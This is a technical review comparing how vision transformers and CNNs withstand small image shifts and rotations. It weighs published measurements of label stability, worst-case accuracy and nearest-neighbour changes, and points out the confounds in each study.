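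The evidence for transformers is much more limited. Shifman and Weiss moved a crop window sideways over a picture of a black widow spider, one pixel at a time, and plotted the probability that DINOv2 gave to the correct class. The probability oscillates, which they attribute to the model's non-overlapping patches. These patches are 14 pixels wide, so the 32 crops cover a little over two periods. They show this oscillation for individual pictures. Their averages over 1,000 pictures cannot show a period, because they are grouped by shift size and the shifts of 1, 3, 5 and 9 pixels are all smaller than a patch. *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks* (2024) takes the effect for granted. When comparing internal representations of ViT-B/16, it uses a shift not divisible by 16 so that the overlapping parts of two crops do not produce identical tokens.

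*Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) provides evidence against a strong ripple. When a crop window moved diagonally by 0 to 16 pixels, the accuracy of both CNNs and ViTs dropped only slightly over the whole range, and the ViTs did as well as CNNs of similar accuracy or a little better. However, average accuracy can hide changes in individual predictions, because a picture that is misclassified after a shift can cancel out another that becomes correctly classified. The comparison between the two families on dog photographs also used a shift of exactly 16 pixels, where the grid of a ViT/16 is aligned again and the theory predicts the least harm.

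In models that answer questions about pictures, the patch grid also makes accuracy vary periodically with the size of a pattern, rather than its position. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) found in *Steal the Patch Size* that such models count the cells of a coloured grid less accurately when the cell size is a multiple of the patch size, because the borders between cells then fall between patches.

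The most systematic work on the offset concerns tasks with an output for every pixel. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, calls the offset of the grid relative to the picture the phase. He ran DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 at four phases half a patch apart, realigned the outputs and averaged them. Without new training, this raised the overlap score on the segmentation dataset ADE20K from 43.8 to 45.2 for DINOv2 and from 48.8 to 49.6 for DINOv3. These gains show that the outputs differ between phases, because averaging identical outputs would not change them.

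Ercan also averaged the tokens of several phases before the first attention layer, so that the transformer ran only once. This lowered DINOv3's overlap score on street scenes from 51.9 to 44.5. The model can evidently process tokens from any one phase well, but not a blend of them, as one would expect if each phase is a separate code for the same picture. The gains from averaging the final outputs are not all due to the grid. In a separate comparison on street scenes, averaging over four ordinary shifts raised the score from 52.9 to 53.2, and averaging over four phases raised it to 53.5.

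## Which architecture withstands the worst combination of shift and rotation better?

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, suspected that large, non-overlapping patches would make ViTs more sensitive to shifts smaller than a patch. To check, they ran the grid search of Engstrom and colleagues on both ViTs and ResNets. ViTs with 16-pixel patches withstood it about as well as ResNets of comparable size, while ViTs with 32-pixel patches did worse. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, used a different search and again found 32-pixel patches far behind 16-pixel ones. In their results, however, the 16-pixel ViTs also did worse than four of the five ResNets.

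### A search over 2,511 combinations

Bhojanapalli and colleagues attacked eight models. Four were ViTs: the base model ViT-B and the larger ViT-L, each with either 16-pixel or 32-pixel patches. The other four were ResNets of different depths and widths, where "x3" in a name means layers three times as wide as usual. Each model came in three versions, one trained only on ImageNet, one trained first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of about 12.8 million pictures, and one trained first on JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million. The last two were then trained further on ImageNet.

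The experimenters squeezed or stretched each picture to 384 by 384 pixels, without cropping it. For each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images, they tried every combination of nine horizontal shifts and nine vertical shifts, equally spaced from −16 to 16 pixels, and 31 angles from −30 to 30 degrees. They chose the shift range to span 32 pixels, the width of the largest patch. They filled the exposed areas with black. Each image had 9 × 9 × 31 = 2,511 versions, which required about 60 million classifications across all the models. The attack succeeded if the model misclassified any version of an image, so the result is a worst-case accuracy.

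Every model was vulnerable. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found, to their surprise, that ViTs with 16-pixel patches mostly kept their positions relative to the ResNets, while ViTs with 32-pixel patches lost much more accuracy than comparable ResNets. They published the accuracies under attack only as a plot, so the exact difference is not available. An accuracy near 50% on 1,000 images also has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so "equivalent" robustness could still mean a difference of a few points in either direction.

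They do give exact accuracies for the same 1,000 images before any transformation. The following table uses the model pairs from their separate experiment on pixel attacks. Each cell lists the ViT's accuracy, then the ResNet's, in percent, with the number of parameters in millions in brackets.

| ViT | ResNet | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (86) | ResNet-101x1 (45) | 77.8 / 77.4 | 83.4 / 82.1 | 85.6 / 82.2 |
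| ViT-L/16 (307) | ResNet-101x3 (401) | 75.4 / 80.2 | 85.3 / 85.8 | 86.4 / 86.1 |
| ViT-B/32 (86) | ResNet-50x3 (207) | 73.0 / 80.6 | 81.1 / 84.4 | 81.2 / 83.9 |
| ViT-L/32 (307) | ResNet-152x4 (965) | 71.5 / 80.0 | 81.9 / 84.6 | 86.7 / 86.1 |

The search for the worst shift and rotation does not reduce the accuracy of 16-pixel ViTs noticeably more than that of ResNets. However, the ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet alone starts almost five points behind its ResNet, so if it keeps that position, it is still behind after the attack.

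### Is it really the patch size?

This test counts an image as a failure if the model gets it wrong before any change, and the 32-pixel ViTs usually start with lower accuracy. Lower starting accuracy alone would not widen the gap. If ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50x3, both trained on ImageNet only, each lost half of the images they initially classify correctly, the gap between them would shrink from 7.6 points to 3.8. But a less accurate model may also be right by narrower margins, and then it would lose a larger share. The best test is ViT-L/32 with JFT-300M, which starts at 86.7%, level with ViT-L/16 and slightly ahead of every ResNet, so its starting accuracy could not explain a deficit under attack. Bhojanapalli and colleagues make no exception for this model in their conclusion, but they do not discuss it separately.

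The pairs in the table are also unevenly matched in size. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are practically the same size, but the ResNet paired with ViT-B/32 is more than four times as large as the one paired with ViT-B/16. If larger ResNets withstand the search better, this puts the 32-pixel models at a disadvantage. Comparing the two ViTs with each other avoids this problem, but they differ in how much computation they do. An image 384 pixels wide gives 24 × 24 = 576 tokens with 16-pixel patches and 144 with 32-pixel patches, so ViT-B/16 does at least four times as much computation per image. Its advantage could come from the extra computation as well as from the finer grid.

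The experiment also doesn't separate shift from rotation. Of the 2,511 versions, one is the untouched image, 80 are pure shifts, 30 are pure rotations, and 2,400 combine the two. The rotations are also much larger movements than the shifts. The smallest rotation, 2 degrees, moves the middle of an image edge by 6.7 pixels, and a 30-degree rotation moves it by 99, while no shift exceeds 16 pixels in either direction. Relative to the width of the image, the shifts are about half as large as those Engstrom and colleagues used.

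Rotation alone can also hurt models with large patches. It misaligns every patch by a different amount and turns the content inside each one. At 30 degrees, the middle of a patch's edge moves by 8.3 pixels relative to the patch's centre if the patch is 32 pixels wide, and by 4.1 if it is 16. The ViTs with 32-pixel patches may have failed more often because of the shifts, the rotations or both. Results on the 81 unrotated versions of each image would have isolated the effect of shifts without extra computation, but Bhojanapalli and colleagues report only the joint result.

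The search shifted pictures in steps of 4 pixels, so it never tried a one-pixel shift. For an unrotated picture, it covered 4 × 4 = 16 of the 256 possible alignments with a 16-pixel grid. For a 32-pixel grid, it covered 8 × 8 = 64 of 1,024, because shifts of −16 and 16 pixels give the same alignment. The search therefore had more distinct alignments in which to find an error when the patch grid was coarser, which may partly explain why ViT/32 did worse than ViT/16. It cannot explain why ViT/32 did worse than the ResNets, whose total stride is also 32 pixels.

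There is some evidence that a finer search would not lower CNN accuracies by much. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) compares a grid of 775 combinations with one of 7,500 and reports only minor reductions in accuracy. That test predates the ViT. A ViT might have more narrow failures between grid points than a CNN, because it takes its 16-pixel step all at once, without overlap. A search of the 2,511 combinations would miss those failures.

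### What pre-training data changed under this attack

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* is best known for the finding that, given enough training data, ViTs are at least as robust as ResNets. That finding is based mainly on tests other than shifts and rotations. One of them, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at five strengths. When trained only on ImageNet, ViT-L/16 classified 49.3% of the corrupted images correctly, and ResNet-101x3 classified 53.4% correctly. With JFT-300M, the ViT did better than the ResNet, at 76.1% to 69.2%.

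For shifts and rotations, Bhojanapalli and colleagues plot the three training collections separately but draw no conclusion about them, and their comparison of the architectures depends only on patch size. On the corruptions in ImageNet-C, more data widened ViT-B/16's lead over ResNet-101x1 from 2 points to almost 9. Under the stronger of two attacks on pixel values, however, more data reversed the ranking. The ViT kept 14.3% accuracy and the ResNet only 2.0% when both were trained on ImageNet alone, but with JFT-300M the ViT had 5.4% and the ResNet 8.1%. Since the effect of more data on the ranking depends on the test, it would be risky to apply the corruption results to shifts and rotations. Only direct measurements can settle the effect there.

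More data raised accuracy on untouched images, by almost eight points for ViT-B/16 between ImageNet and JFT-300M. This also raises the highest possible worst-case accuracy. The paper gives no figures on whether more data raises the share of correctly classified images that stay correctly classified under the attack.

### A search with scaling added

Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers under combinations of rotations within ±20 degrees, horizontal and vertical shifts within ±22.4 pixels (a tenth of the width of a 224-pixel image) and changes of size within ±10%. A fine grid over all four quantities takes a great many evaluations, so they wrote a program, GeoRobust, that concentrates on the combinations likely to be the worst.

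For each combination $\theta$ of angle, shifts and scale, the program computes the margin by which the correct class $y$ wins,

$$\ell(\theta) = F_y(t_\theta(x)) - \max_{k \neq y} F_k(t_\theta(x)),$$

where $F_k$ is the network's score for class $k$ and $t_\theta(x)$ the transformed picture. A negative margin is a misclassification, so the task is to find the lowest margin. GeoRobust treats the allowed combinations as a four-dimensional box and starts with the untouched picture at its centre. It then divides the box into thirds along its sides and computes the margin at the centre of each new box. If the margin cannot change faster than some rate $K$, then the lowest margin in a box with centre $c$ and half-length $\sigma$ is at least

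$$\ell(c) - K\sigma.$$

$K$ is unknown for a large network, so the program divides every box that would have the lowest limit of all for some value of $K$. In practice, these are small boxes around the worst cases found so far and large boxes that could still contain a worse case. This way, the program doesn't get stuck among harmless angles the way a gradient search does. After five divisions along each side, neighbouring shifts are less than 0.2 pixels apart, compared with 4 pixels in the 2021 grid.

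The program also estimates the lowest value the margin could still reach, using the steepest change it has observed as $K$. If this estimate is positive, it counts the image as verified. Steeper changes than the ones observed can exist, so I would read the verified accuracy as an estimate of the lower limit. The method does converge to the true minimum if it runs long enough.

In a preliminary test on ResNet-50, GeoRobust and a grid search both lowered accuracy from 74% to 46%, while random tries lowered it to 49%. GeoRobust lowered it to 58% with rotation alone and to 57% with shift alone. Rotation and shift were thus about equally harmful with these ranges, whereas rotation was far more harmful in the experiment of Engstrom and colleagues. Wang and colleagues did not separate the effects of rotation and shift for any transformer.

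The table below lists 12 of their 18 models. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of initially correctly classified images that the model still classified correctly under the worst shift and rotation the search found. BEiT is a transformer much like ViT, but it was first trained to predict the content of hidden patches. gMLP also splits the image into patches but combines them without the usual attention.

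| Model | Untouched | Worst case found | Verified | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% | 69% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% | 68% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.4% | 53.8% | 46.2% | 68% |
| Inception v4 (CNN) | 78.4% | 40.2% | 36.4% | 51% |
| ViT/32 | 75.6% | 23.4% | 19.0% | 31% |
| ViT/16 | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% | 51% |
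| ViT-L/16 | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% | 59% |
| Swin | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% | 43% |
| BEiT/16 | 83.8% | 56.4% | 52.0% | 67% |
| BEiT-L/16 | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% | 77% |
| gMLP | 78.0% | 40.8% | 36.8% | 52% |

The patch-size effect appears again. ViT/32 starts 5.8 points below ViT/16 in accuracy and ends 17.8 points below it. Its lower starting accuracy is not the main cause of the final gap, because ViT/32 keeps 31% of its starting accuracy while ViT/16 keeps 51%. The comparison still does not separate patch size from computation, or shift from rotation, and this search also adds scaling.

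Swin did worse than ViT/16 despite its 4-pixel patches, so small input patches alone did not protect it. This result is consistent with the count of aligned shifts given earlier, but a single trained model is weak evidence.

### Why the two comparisons disagree about 16-pixel patches

ResNet-101 was 13 points more accurate than ViT/16 in the worst case found, and even its verified accuracy of 48.2% is higher than ViT/16's 41.2% in that search. The result for ResNet-50 is less certain because its true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 31% to 54%. Most of the accuracies are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a sample of about 500 images and a standard error of about 2 points, so ResNet-101's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

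The finer search is one possible explanation. It can test shifts of fractions of a pixel, and if ViTs have more narrow failures than CNNs, it will find more of them. Scaling may matter too, because resizing a picture changes how its details are divided among the patches. The two comparisons also differ in how the models were trained, which I think is the more serious problem. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared ViTs and ResNets trained on the same three datasets. Wang and colleagues took their models from TIMM, a public library whose models come from many teams with different training procedures.

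Their table shows how much results can vary within one family. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 have the same total stride, yet they ended at 10.6% and 54.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that depth helps more than width and that robustness rises with the number of parameters. The results for the larger ViT and the larger BEiT support the idea that size helps. However, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 ended within half a point of one another, so depth can hardly explain the 43-point gap between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Differences in training are a more plausible cause. Training specifically against pixel attacks made little difference, as an Inception v3 trained this way ended at 30.6% and an ordinary one at 28.2%.

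The 16-pixel grid probably doesn't explain ViT/16's deficit, because BEiT divides images along the same grid and did about as well as the best ResNets in this search. Its large version did better than every CNN tested. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning from hidden patches may help BEiT with geometry, but its relative positional encoding may also contribute.

I would give more weight to the 2021 comparison in judging which family is better, because it matched the training data, and use the 2023 figures mainly for the effect of patch size. Neither supports the claim that ViTs with 16-pixel patches are inherently more fragile than CNNs under combined shifts and rotations, though ViTs with 32-pixel patches did worse in both.

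### Newer models

No published study seems to have compared ConvNeXt, CLIP, DINOv2 or DINOv3 by searching over shifts and rotations together. This gap matters because CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions, and the two DINO models are the sort of transformer now common in practice. The later worst-case tests on transformers, by Ding and colleagues, Shifman and Weiss in 2024, and Michaeli and Soudry in 2025, searched only over shifts. Ding and colleagues looked for the worst of 30 shifts and applied rotations only at random.

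*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) applies the GeoRobust search method to a system that estimates position and orientation from camera images, with rotations that imitate an aircraft in turbulence. From ±2 to ±30 degrees, GeoRobust found more failures than random tries, and a gradient attack did no better than random tries. Testing the newer classifiers on combined shifts and rotations would need a search of this kind. Reporting the shift-only and rotation-only results separately would show which movement makes large patches fail.

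## Which architecture is more stable when the image is only shifted?

Neither transformers nor CNNs consistently give more stable labels when an image is shifted. In one comparison of the vectors from which networks compute their labels, a CNN's were more stable than a plain ViT's, though the two networks were not closely matched. In 2021, *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* concluded that transformers withstand small camera shifts about as well as CNNs, and that neither family loses much accuracy. In 2024, Shifman and Weiss reported that moving an image by a single pixel can change the output of leading transformers for about 40% of images. Both results can be true of the same network, because the first concerns overall accuracy and the second concerns how often the output changes.

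### Average accuracy under crop shifts

The 2021 study compared four CNNs (ResNet-50, Wide-ResNet-50-2, ResNeXt-50 and EfficientNetV2-L) with two transformers, ViT-L and Swin-L. Kim, Choi and colleagues later published it in *Pattern Recognition* as *Improved robustness of vision transformers via prelayernorm in patch embedding* (2023). They took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on two smaller datasets, Stanford Cars and Stanford Dogs, holding back 15% of the images for testing.

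The crop-shift test moved the usual 224-pixel window by up to 16 pixels, always by the same distance horizontally and vertically. Accuracy fell only slightly for all six networks. The results were published as curves, without the values listed.

Kim and colleagues compared the two families on pictures of dogs by plotting each network's accuracy after a 16-pixel shift against its accuracy on the centred picture. They drew a line through the four CNNs, so a transformer below the line would lose more accuracy than a CNN that did equally well on centred pictures. The transformers lay close to the line or slightly above it. However, four points define the line only loosely, and as noted earlier, a 16-pixel shift realigns the grid of a ViT/16.

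All six networks went through the same further training, so Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to architecture. This argument is weakened because the networks did not share the same initial training, which can affect robustness even after identical further training. When Kim and colleagues started from DeiT, which has the same architecture as ViT but different initial training, the resulting network coped better with changes in contrast than the one that started from ViT.

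Maheshwari (2022), in *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, gives exact figures for a similar test, which moved each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images left, right, up or down by a fixed percentage of its width or height. The table gives the loss of accuracy for three of the four networks tested, in percentage points averaged over the four directions.

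| Shift | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 76.13% | 78.31% | 76.56% |
| 2% | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 5.31 | 4.59 | 5.04 |

In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 2% shift is about 4.5 pixels. With this shift, ViT-B/16 gives 49 fewer correct answers out of 50,000, and ResNet-152 gives 36 fewer. At every distance, the ViT's loss in accuracy lies between those of the two ResNets. A 25% shift moves a quarter of the picture out of the frame, so much of the loss at that distance must come from missing content. These figures support the 2021 conclusion that small shifts barely reduce average accuracy and that the two families are hard to tell apart by this measure.

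### How many changed labels an average can hide

Let $a$ be the share of images that a shift turns from right to wrong, $b$ the share it turns from wrong to right, and $c$ the share whose label changes from one wrong class to another. Then

$$\text{loss of accuracy} = a - b, \qquad \text{share of changed labels} = a + b + c.$$

Suppose that when 1,000 images are shifted, 20 correct labels become wrong, 19 wrong labels become correct, and 16 wrong labels change to other wrong labels. Accuracy falls by only 0.1 points, but 55 labels have changed, so consistency is 94.5%. Many labels can therefore change even when accuracy falls only slightly.

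It makes sense that $a$ and $b$ nearly cancel for small shifts, because a centred crop is not special to a network trained on random crops. If an image lies near the border between two classes, the network may classify it correctly at one offset and incorrectly at the next, and the centred crop is about as likely to be classified correctly as any other. A shift therefore changes which images are misclassified, but the total number of errors stays almost the same. Average accuracy is the relevant figure for someone who classifies a large archive once, but it is of little use for a video camera, whose label for the same object should not flicker from frame to frame.

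### Labels under shifts of one to nine pixels

Shifman and Weiss also used crop shifts, on a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet validation images whose object stays in view, but they counted changes in the predicted label instead of correct answers. They report these changes for five unmodified networks. Three are CNNs (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Large), and two represent training on very large collections. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2 was trained on a large collection of unlabeled images.

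Each cell below gives worst-case stability first and consistency second, both in percent.

| Model | Accuracy | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.74 | 86.45 / 94.50 | 78.16 / 93.13 | 74.08 / 92.42 | 69.78 / 91.60 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.29 | 89.79 / 96.10 | 82.37 / 94.64 | 78.77 / 93.72 | 75.18 / 92.79 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47 | 94.35 / 97.92 | 89.82 / 97.19 | 87.62 / 96.76 | 85.65 / 96.33 |
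| OpenCLIP | 69.33 | 85.37 / 94.44 | 74.55 / 92.53 | 69.40 / 91.47 | 65.25 / 90.54 |
| DINOv2 | 84.11 | 93.45 / 97.60 | 88.50 / 96.66 | 86.26 / 96.21 | 84.16 / 95.87 |

A random one-pixel shift changed ResNet-50's label 5.5% of the time. That is close to the 6.1% Azulay and Weiss found for the PyTorch version in 2018, so the basic effect replicates well.

The transformers rank second and last of the five models in worst-case stability. The stability ranking matches the accuracy ranking regardless of architecture, except that ConvNeXt-L and DINOv2 trade places. Shifman and Weiss also note that a model's accuracy contributes to the stability of its labels. A plausible reason is that an accurate network has fewer images near a border between classes. DINOv2's labels were less stable on ImageNet-A, a collection of images chosen because classifiers get them wrong, than on ordinary ImageNet.

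With 1,000 images, each worst-case figure for a one-pixel shift has a standard error of about one percentage point. The gaps between ConvNeXt-L and DINOv2 (0.9 points) and between ResNet-50 and OpenCLIP (1.1 points) are therefore within the noise. At nine pixels, the gap between ResNet-50 and OpenCLIP grows to 4.5 points, about twice its standard error.

The two figures in each cell also give a rough idea of how the harmful shifts are distributed. For ResNet-50, 13.55% of images have at least one harmful one-pixel shift, and a random one-pixel shift is harmful for 5.5%. If both figures cover the same set of shifts, the model's label for an unstable image changes under about 41% of them on average. The share is 37 or 38% for the other four models. At nine pixels it is 26 to 29% for all five, and the two transformers fall within the range of the CNNs. If the transformers failed under only a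 few shifts per image, their shares would be lower. The whole-pixel results therefore show no sign of such narrow failures, which could have explained why a finer search hurt ViTs more than a coarse one.

The table also gives a lower bound on each model's accuracy when an adversary chooses the shift. Even if DINOv2 had correctly classified every image that is unstable at nine pixels, its worst-case accuracy would still be at least 84.11 − 15.84 = 68.3%. The same calculation gives 69.1% for ConvNeXt-L and 46.5% for ResNet-50.

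### Where the 40% comes from

The 40% in the abstract comes from the nearest-neighbour test, which counts a failure when the shifted picture's vector has a different best match among 1,300 other pictures of the same class. Shifman and Weiss added this test because other programs often use the vector directly, for example to search for similar pictures. A shift almost always changes the vector a little, so they needed a threshold for changes that matter.

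| Model | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT | 37.21 / 71.02 | 14.52 / 61.90 | 8.93 / 56.95 | 6.40 / 52.43 |
| ResNet-50 | 46.33 / 75.96 | 25.08 / 70.23 | 17.44 / 67.24 | 10.39 / 63.44 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 59.16 / 83.09 | 37.53 / 77.54 | 29.07 / 74.29 | 21.20 / 70.86 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 65.58 / 86.33 | 45.70 / 82.15 | 37.35 / 79.75 | 29.13 / 77.38 |
| OpenCLIP | 57.01 / 81.98 | 35.28 / 76.16 | 27.81 / 72.99 | 22.22 / 70.25 |
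| DINOv2 | 62.42 / 84.77 | 40.74 / 79.26 | 32.68 / 76.62 | 26.91 / 74.79 |

At least one of the allowed one-pixel shifts changes the nearest neighbour for 37.6% of images with DINOv2 and 43.0% with OpenCLIP. These worst-case rates are the basis for the headline figure of "approximately 40%". A random one-pixel shift changes the nearest neighbour for 15% and 18% of images, respectively. The label changes far less often. With DINOv2, at least one one-pixel shift changes the label for 6.6% of images, and a random one does so for 2.4%. Shifman and Weiss published the same headline figure at the European Conference on Computer Vision later in 2024 and do not appear to have revised the preprint since.

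The nearest-neighbour test is strict because the candidates are so alike. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances from the picture's vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and suppose a shift moves the vector by a distance $e$. The first distance can grow to at most $d_1 + e$, and the distance to any other candidate can shrink to no less than $d_2 - e$. The nearest neighbour therefore cannot change as long as

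$$e < \frac{d_2 - d_1}{2}.$$

Among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, the two best matches may be almost equally close, so a tiny shift can swap them. When Shifman and Weiss ran DINOv2 on all 1,024 crops of a photograph of a baby with a lens cap, the nearest neighbour switched back and forth among four pictures. They point out that these pictures resemble the original, so the vectors are meaningful even though the search result is unstable.

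A network's score on this test thus depends on how far a shift moves its vectors and how close together it places the vectors of pictures in the same class. It also depends on the choice of pictures. DINOv2's worst-case figure for a one-pixel shift was 74.94% on Places365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and harbours, compared with 62.42% on ImageNet. Its accuracy on Places365 was only 49.03%, so high accuracy does not explain why nearest neighbours are stable.

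The plain ViT has figures only for this test, and they are the lowest in the table. At one pixel, its worst-case figure is nine points below ResNet-50's, a gap several times its standard error. Shifman and Weiss describe both networks as trained on ImageNet with labels in the ordinary way, and the networks' accuracies are within half a point of each other, so this is the closest of their comparisons to a test of the architecture.

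It's still a weak basis for a general claim. The paper gives neither the size nor the patch width of the ViT, and it cites a different 2020 paper for the model, *Visual Transformers*, instead of the one by Dosovitskiy and colleagues. The ViT may also place images of the same class closer together than ResNet-50 does, which would lower its score even if shifts moved its vectors no further than ResNet-50's. Finally, ConvNeXt-T, also a CNN, beats ResNet-50 by almost 13 points, a larger gap than the one between ResNet-50 and the ViT.

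### One network, four failure rates

ResNet-50 appears in both Maheshwari's test and that of Shifman and Weiss, with nearly the same accuracy on unshifted images. Here is how it responds to shifts of about five pixels, by measure:

| What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Net loss of correct answers (shift of 2%) | 0.3% |
| Label changes under a random shift | 7.6% |
| Label changes under some allowed shift | 25.9% |
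| Nearest neighbour changes under some allowed shift | 82.6% |

The first row comes from Maheshwari and the others from Shifman and Weiss. The protocols differ somewhat, since Maheshwari moved the image itself and did not restrict the test to pictures whose object stays in view. These differences can hardly explain a ratio of almost 300 between the first row and the last. A reader who saw only one of those two rows could conclude that ResNet-50 is either stable or unusable for image search, depending on the row.

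Which of two networks is more stable can also depend on the measure. The next table gives the transformer's figure minus the CNN's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the transformer was more stable.

| Transformer and CNN | Label, random, 1 pixel | Label, worst, 1 pixel | Label, worst, 9 pixels | Neighbour, worst, 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP and ResNet-50 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −4.5 | +10.7 |
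| DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −3.2 |
| DINOv2 and ResNet-50 | +3.1 | +7.0 | +14.4 | +16.1 |
| Plain ViT and ResNet-50 | no figure | no figure | no figure | −9.1 |

OpenCLIP and ResNet-50 are tied on consistency. ResNet-50 is ahead in the worst case over nine pixels, and OpenCLIP is far ahead for nearest neighbours. One possible reason is that captions distinguish between pictures of the same class, which may lead OpenCLIP to spread them out more than a network trained only on class labels does. This can't be the full explanation, because ConvNeXt-T also learned from labels and did slightly better than OpenCLIP at one pixel.

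On all four measures, DINOv2 is clearly more stable than ResNet-50 but slightly less stable than ConvNeXt-L. A comparison of one transformer and one CNN from this list can therefore favor either architecture, even if the measurements are correct.

### What the comparison leaves unmatched

Shifman and Weiss wanted to show that two popular remedies, very large training sets and networks redesigned to avoid aliasing, still leave models vulnerable to small camera shifts. They were not trying to rank the architectures, so it was reasonable to use the best published models as they were. As a result, the transformers and CNNs in their tables differ in several ways at once.

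The models differ most in their training data. The three CNNs were trained on ImageNet, while OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were trained on far more images and with different objectives. ConvNeXt-L did as well as DINOv2 despite having less training data. Comparing these models cannot show whether more data helps when the architecture stays fixed.

The models also differ in size. ConvNeXt-L is several times as large as ConvNeXt-T, and its worst-case stability at one pixel is 4.6 points higher. That difference is larger than the gap between any transformer and CNN of similar accuracy in the table of labels. Differences in accuracy on unshifted images also distort the comparison, because label stability closely follows accuracy. DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L are the only transformer and CNN in that table with accuracies within a point of each other, and their label stability is nearly the same.

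Shifman and Weiss also used different methods to turn the models' vectors into labels. They measured the accuracy of most models with a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the vector's entries per class. For OpenCLIP and the plain ViT, they used a vote among the nearest training pictures. Replacing a single neighbour can flip the vote, so if they also measured OpenCLIP's label stability by voting, some of its instability may come from the voting rather than the network. OpenCLIP's good results for nearest neighbours fit this explanation but don't prove it.

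A fairer test would train both families on the same images, give them the same kind of final classifier, and compare networks of equal accuracy. The 2021 study matched only the last stage of training and measured only average accuracy.

### Newer encoders and models that answer questions about pictures

No one seems to have published this kind of comparison for the image encoders of 2025 and 2026. The existing tests cover only transformers. Ercan, whose segmentation tests with grid offsets were described earlier, also tested DINOv2 and DINOv3 on matching points between photographs of the same scene. Averaging over four offsets of the patch grid raised the share of correct matches from 24.4% to 28.2% for DINOv2 and from 39.0% to 40.0% for DINOv3.

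The vectors also varied less between offsets in DINOv3, with a variance of 0.000082 compared with 0.000140. The newer encoder may therefore be less sensitive to where the grid starts, although variance also depends on the overall scale of a network's vectors. Ercan did not test any CNNs or measure whether an image's predicted label changed.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, contain an image encoder. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, cyclically shifted pictures left or right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels and checked whether the answer changed. The questions come from NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two pictures that require different answers, so a model cannot rely on the question alone. The table shows how often a single shift changed the answer and how many picture-question pairs had a changed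 answer for at least one of the eight shifts.

| Model | Answers changed | Pairs changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |

For the last two, Rosenfeld and colleagues used only the first 560 pictures, and they used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows two monarch butterflies, and "no" after the picture is shifted by two pixels. The probability of the answer varies widely with the offset rather than staying near 50%.

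How often a shift changes the answer depends on the question. On SeedBench, a broader collection of questions, shifts changed the answer at least once for 31% of questions about counting objects or reading text, but only 14% of questions about the whole scene. Text and small objects contain fine detail, which a shift redistributes most strongly among the patches. However, counting is also harder, which may explain part of the difference, since Rosenfeld and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between stability and confidence.

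These figures can't be compared with those for classifiers. The five open models all have transformer encoders, and OpenAI and Google have not published their encoder designs, so there is no CNN to compare with. Resizing also changes the effective shift. Rosenfeld and colleagues limited images to 1,024 pixels, and LLaVA then shrinks them to 336, so a 4-pixel shift in an image 1,024 pixels wide is only 1.3 pixels when it reaches the encoder. This may partly explain why LLaVA looks the most stable.

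The language part of the model also adds instability. When questions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B were reworded without changing their meaning, the answer stayed the same in every version for only 67% of pairs. Some of the answers that change after a shift may therefore have been so unstable already that almost any small disturbance would have changed them.

*Token Warping Helps MLLMs Look from Nearby Viewpoints* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. The model it tested performed well even when each patch was cut from a position slightly off the regular grid. Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted the whole image instead. Even if the displacement had been the same, good average performance would be compatible with Rosenfeld and colleagues' results, since at least 92% of the answers in their table stay the same after a shift.

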